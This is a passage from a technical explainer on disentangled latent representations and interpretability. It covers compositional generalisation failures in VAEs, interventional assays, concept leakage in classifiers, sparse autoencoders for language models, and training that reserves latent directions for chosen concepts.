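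The conditions also allow some codes that MIG penalises. If one axis gives a metal object's temperature in Celsius and another gives it in Fahrenheit, both axes are easy to name, but the mutual information gap for temperature is zero.

A rotation encoded as a cosine and a sine fails the second condition, since neither value keeps rising as the angle increases. In such cases, Marconato and colleagues let a person name a block of axes together. The block may mix its concepts, as long as the person can understand the mixture and anticipate how it changes. Position coordinates that have been rotated and rescaled would probably qualify, but a block that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky probably would not. Marconato and colleagues leave this condition to user studies because there is no formula for what a person can understand.

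### Combinations that were missing from training

A name that fits an axis on the training images may not fit it on new ones. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this with new combinations of familiar factor values. To get models that separated the factors well, they trained them on a composition task. The model received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to draw the first image with the shape from the second. It encoded both images, combined their codes according to the instruction, and decoded the result. It also had to reconstruct the two original images. The models they present typically had DCI-based alignment scores above 0.95.

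For dSprites, the researchers left out of training every image with a square in the right half, which removed 122,880 of the 737,280 images. The remaining images still included squares on the left, and hearts and ellipses on the right. The table shows typical results for this and four similar tests.

| Dataset | Combination missing from training | Reconstruction of the missing combination |
|---|---|---|
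| dSprites | Squares on the right | Correct position, wrong shape, such as an ellipse |
| 3D Shapes | Pills in blue or purple hues | Correct hue, wrong shape, such as a sphere |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | Cylinders in half of the vertical range | Correct height, wrong shape, such as a pyramid |
| 3D Shapes | Warm floor hues with cold wall hues | Correct |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | Cylinders or spheres with a salmon background | Correct |

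The encoder partly caused the failures. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, its codes for unseen combinations overlapped with its codes for training combinations. On MPI3D, the codes moved less but became more variable. Someone who had correctly labelled the shape axis would therefore read the wrong shape for a square on the right from the code alone.

Two further tests isolated the encoder. In one, Montero and colleagues trained it to output the true factor values, without a decoder. In the other, they trained a whole model on the complete dataset, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder on the reduced dataset. The encoder failed on the missing combinations in both tests.

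Montero and colleagues attribute the difference between the failures and the successes to which pixels each factor controls. Floor hue and wall hue affect separate parts of a picture, so a model can learn a separate rule for each. But shape and position jointly determine the same pixels. If a model's training images show squares only on the left, separate rules for shape and position aren't enough to work out how a square would look on the right.

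Shape is also discrete, but other results make it less likely that this was the real obstacle. The models handled new combinations of shape and background colour on MPI3D. CascadeVAE, a model with both discrete and continuous axes, still failed on the missing squares. The Commutative Lie Group VAE, which represents transformations as matrices, succeeded with floor and wall hues but failed when the missing combinations involved shape.

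*Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) describes a similar error on 3D Shapes. When test images combined object colours and shapes that had not occurred together in training, the baseline models mostly reproduced the colour but often drew the shape that had accompanied it in training.

These failures don't rule out all generalisation. Even Träuble and colleagues' model with mixed axes could reconstruct some unseen combinations, and Montero and colleagues found larger errors in shape than in position, size or colour. But their models failed despite high separation scores on familiar combinations, so such a score cannot show that an axis will keep its meaning on others.

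### Changing an axis and reading it back

An axis can also change meaning because of the values on other axes. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, measured this by comparing what they put into the decoder with what the encoder read from the resulting picture. For each pair of axes j and k, their test works as follows:

1. Draw a random code, decode it and encode the picture.
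2. Replace the value on axis j with another random value and leave the other axes alone.
3. Decode the new code and encode the new picture.
4. Record how much the encoder's reading on axis k has changed.

Averaging over many codes gives the response

Mⱼₖ = √(½ E[(ẑₖ′ − ẑₖ)²])

where ẑₖ and ẑₖ′ are the readings on axis k before and after the change. If the encoder recovers axis j perfectly, the response of j to itself is 1, because two independent standard normal values have an average squared difference of 2. For a collapsed axis it is 0. If the axes work independently, changing j produces no response on any other axis.

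Leeb and colleagues applied the test to a β-VAE with β = 4 and 24 axes, trained on 3D Shapes. Their results cover 11 of these axes. Size had one axis, and shape, orientation and each of the three hues had two. The table gives the responses for size and shape.

| Axis changed | Response of axis 4 (shape) | Response of axis 20 (size) | Response of axis 21 (shape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis 4 (shape) | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
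| Axis 20 (size) | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Axis 21 (shape) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

Changing the size axis somewhat affected the encoder's reading of shape, while changing the shape axes barely affected its reading of size. Leeb and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as a causal link from size to shape in the model's generative process. Size and shape are independent in the dataset, so the link must come from the model. Someone moving the size slider while looking at a cube might not notice the link if the shape changed only for other objects.

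The test also corrects a misleading result from DCI, which gave axis 4 a 13 per cent share of the importance for size. When only size could vary in the test, changing axis 4 produced a response of 0.02, compared with 0.99 for axis 20. Axis 4 could help to predict size, but moving it barely changed it. Someone who wants to control a picture needs to know what moving an axis does more than what the axis predicts.

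The two axes for floor hue affected each other about equally, with responses of 0.18 and 0.16. Leeb and colleagues take such mutual responses as a sign that people should read the two axes together. When they plotted the codes on these axes, they found ten clusters, one for each floor hue.

The meaning of an axis may also be less reliable between the codes of real images than near them. Leeb and colleagues joined two codes by a straight line across the two orientation axes, and the pictures from the middle of the line had blurred, unrealistic shadows. A path that stayed closer to the codes of real images gave better pictures.

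To compare models, Leeb and colleagues calculate a score for how much of each axis's response belongs to a single factor. With 24 axes, the score rose from 0.52 at β = 1 to 0.72 at β = 4 and 0.78 at β = 8. The 11 axes described above would score about 0.96 by the same formula, so their model seems to be an unusually clean example. Earlier comparisons found that training runs with the same settings can differ a lot.

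Because the method relies on the encoder, it can't show why the shape reading changes when someone moves the size axis. The decoder may have drawn a different shape, or the encoder may have misread the same shape at a new size. Montero and colleagues' results show that such misreadings happen. A separate shape classifier, or a person looking at the pictures, could determine which occurred. The method also examines one axis at a time, so it can miss structure that lies at an angle to the axes. It can find links between axes without labels, but it needs labels to name them.

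### How the decoder uses a separated code

An axis could have a good name and a constant meaning without explaining how the model computes its output. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied this computation in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. Their networks were decoders only, not VAEs, and had to draw a soft-edged blob from its exact horizontal and vertical coordinates, given on separate inputs. Because there was no encoder, an imperfect one could not have caused any of the errors.

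The blobs in the training images appeared everywhere except in a large central square. Every horizontal and every vertical position occurred in training, but the combinations inside the square did not. When the researchers asked for a blob there, the networks typically drew several. The extra blobs appeared at places from the training data that shared one coordinate with the request.

Liang and colleagues explain this with a measure of how similar the network treats two positions. Let κₓ be 1 if their horizontal coordinates match and 0 otherwise, and let κᵧ do the same for the vertical ones. A network that combined the coordinates properly would treat two positions as the same only if both matched, which is the product κₓκᵧ. The trained networks behaved more like

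κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ

which equals 1 if either coordinate matches. For two positions in the same column but different rows, the product is 0 and this expression is 1. A request for an unseen position therefore brings up remembered pictures from the same column and the same row, and the network adds them together.

The researchers also followed the two coordinates through the network's layers. For each layer they calculated the matrix g = JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of that layer's output with respect to the coordinates, and scored the separation as

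1 − |gₓᵧ| / (|gₓₓ| + |gᵧᵧ|)

The score is 1 if the two coordinates have orthogonal effects. It can't fall below 0.5, even if both coordinates have exactly the same effect, so 0.6 is close to the worst possible score. For example, a pair of orthogonal directions with strengths of 3 and 1, turned by 45 degrees, gives 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. In the trained networks, separation declined with depth, and the distortion was greatest for the missing positions. The code looked perfect at the inputs, so inspecting only the inputs would not have revealed these problems.

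The decoder's design can help models handle the missing region. Liang and colleagues report that networks could draw blobs there when changes to the architecture or the training data forced them to represent each coordinate directly in the space of the picture. Similarly, Montero and colleagues' models correctly encoded circles in a missing central region when their decoder received each pixel's coordinates along with the code. But the models failed again with the same decoder when there were two possible shapes.

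### Explaining a classifier with latent axes

In some classifiers, a network extracts named axes, or "concepts", and a simple final layer computes a weighted sum of them. The explanation of a prediction is then a list of concept values and weights. This list describes the final layer exactly, but it misleads people if the concepts carry information beyond what their names describe, a problem known as concept leakage.

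Marconato and colleagues discuss an example based on dSprites, in which researchers trained a network to extract shape and size from images where the object was always in the centre. The researchers then moved the objects and trained a classifier to tell, from the extracted shape and size alone, whether each object was nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. The classifier did better than chance, although shape and size should be useless for this task. The network had never seen objects away from the centre, so its shape and size values changed with position. An explanation based on the names of these values would attribute the classifier's decision to shape and size, when it depended on position.

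Marconato and colleagues measure leakage as how much a predictor's average log-likelihood improves when it can use the concepts. If two labels are equally common, the best predictor without the concepts has an average log-likelihood of −ln 2, or −0.69 nats. If the shape and size values raised this to −0.50, the leakage would be 0.19 nats. Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage is zero if the concepts contain no information about the irrelevant factors.

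They also claim the converse, that zero leakage means the concepts contain no such information, but their argument applies an inequality in the wrong direction. Suppose the shape value also encodes vertical position, and the label depends only on horizontal position. If the two positions are independent, the leakage is zero for this label even though the shape value contains information about position. Passing the test on one task therefore doesn't show that a concept is free of leakage on other tasks.

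Latent axes can also help explain a classifier that doesn't use them. The method in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate generative model with two groups of latent variables. Training rewards the first group for influencing the classifier's output and both groups for representing the data well. A user can then move an influential axis and watch the generated image and the classifier's prediction change together.

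Suppose a classifier distinguishes 3s from 8s, and changing the value on one axis closes the gaps on the left side of a 3 and changes the predicted label to 8. This is evidence about the classifier's behaviour, because changing the picture changed the prediction, but it does not show which internal steps the classifier used. Two classifiers that gave the same output for every image would receive the same explanation, even if they computed that output in different ways.

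The explanation also covers only images the generative model can produce. If a classifier relies on a fine texture that the VAE blurs, none of the axes can reveal it. A traversal can pass through regions without real data, as the one in Vanbrabant and colleagues' user study did, and so explain predictions the classifier may never have to make.

The axis that best explains a classifier may combine properties that a disentangled model would separate. Suppose a classifier scores each heart by the sum of its size and horizontal position, which are independent and standardised. An axis that carries this sum correlates perfectly with the score, while separate axes for size and position correlate with it at only 0.71 each. The separate axes are useful for naming the properties of the image, but someone who wants to know what the classifier responds to needs the mixed axis.

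### Separate features in language models

Researchers who study large language models also look for separate, readable features, but most of them start from a model that has already been trained. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A single number often has no clear meaning, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that correspond to directions in this space. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list h and back:

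h = f(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂h + b

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and f sets many entries to zero. Training makes x̂ resemble x while keeping most of h at zero. Each column of W₂ is then a candidate feature, which is active when the corresponding entry of h is nonzero. Unlike a VAE, which uses a short code and a prior to limit information, a sparse autoencoder has a long code and limits how many entries are active at once.

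Sparsity doesn't determine a unique set of features. A common penalty adds up the absolute values in h. The penalty and the reconstruction are the same whether a concept appears as one feature with a value of 2 or as two features with the same direction and a value of 1 each. Two people could therefore train equally good sparse autoencoders on the same model and get different lists of features. This ambiguity resembles the one the impossibility theorem describes for VAEs, although the theorem doesn't cover this case.

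Stronger sparsity tends to make the features look clearer but the reconstruction less accurate, so the features may omit something the language model uses. Researchers can measure this by replacing x with x̂ in the language model and checking how much the output changes. The features' names can also be wrong. Because there are so many features, researchers often ask another language model to describe them, but a plausible description does not show that people would agree on the name or that the feature means the same thing in every text.

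Recent evidence on how well these features work is mixed. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for steering, which means changing a language model's activations to push its output towards a chosen concept. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and no method that altered the activations beat a plain written instruction on the basic task. A direct reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, had appeared by mid-2026. Steering tests whether a feature is useful for controlling the model, so a poor result doesn't prove that the feature is misnamed. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that attempts to reverse-engineer whole models had made too little progress on near-term goals.

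Interventions can provide stronger evidence than names, but they can also mislead. In a common test, researchers replace part of a model's activations with values from another input and check whether the output changes as predicted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any structure in a network. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence if the method is simple and also works on cases the researchers did not use to fit it.

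### Structure imposed during training

An alternative is to decide where a concept should go before training starts. In a small experiment from 2025, an ordinary autoencoder compressed RGB colours into a code with four axes. Training pulled the codes of colours labelled "red" towards the point (1, 0, 0, 0). Other penalties pushed codes towards length 1, encouraged hues to stay in the plane of the first two axes, and kept different colours apart.

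The labels were deliberately unreliable. With r, g and b between 0 and 1, a colour received the label "red" with probability

½(r − rg/2 − rb/2)¹⁰

Pure red received the label half of the time, while an orange with r = 1, g = 0.5 and b = 0 received it with probability ½ × 0.75¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Even with such labels, red ended up near its assigned place, and the bright hues formed a colour wheel around the first two axes.

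The wheel is round because points of length 1 in a plane always lie on a circle. Training arranged the hues in a sensible order, which the penalties did not specify. But fixing red alone can't determine which way the hues run around the wheel, because a mirror image of the code, with yellow and magenta swapped across the red axis, satisfies all the penalties equally well. The designer therefore knows in advance where red will be but has to check where the other colours are.

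This network had only a few hundred parameters and was neither a VAE nor a language model. The experiment tested whether the planned structure formed, and using that structure to control a model was left to later work. Colours also have a simple geometry and exact labels, which a concept such as deception lacks. So far, the result shows only that a designer can reserve a place for a concept in a tiny network, not that a large model would keep everything related to the concept there.

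*Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) reviews work that combines VAEs with language models directly. These models encode a whole sentence as a latent code and then generate text from it. One example, Optimus, uses BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder. Researchers hope that moving a code in a known direction will change one property of the sentence, for instance turning "I love this movie" into "I hate this movie".

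A language decoder can often predict the next word from the previous ones, so it may not need the latent code. Optimus can supply the code as an extra item for GPT-2's attention mechanism, which selects the information used at each step. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the decoder more likely to ignore the code, which can make collapse worse. They describe alternatives, such as adding the code to every item the mechanism reads. If the decoder still ignores the code, the code's axes have no effect on the text, so even accurate names for them don't help explain it.
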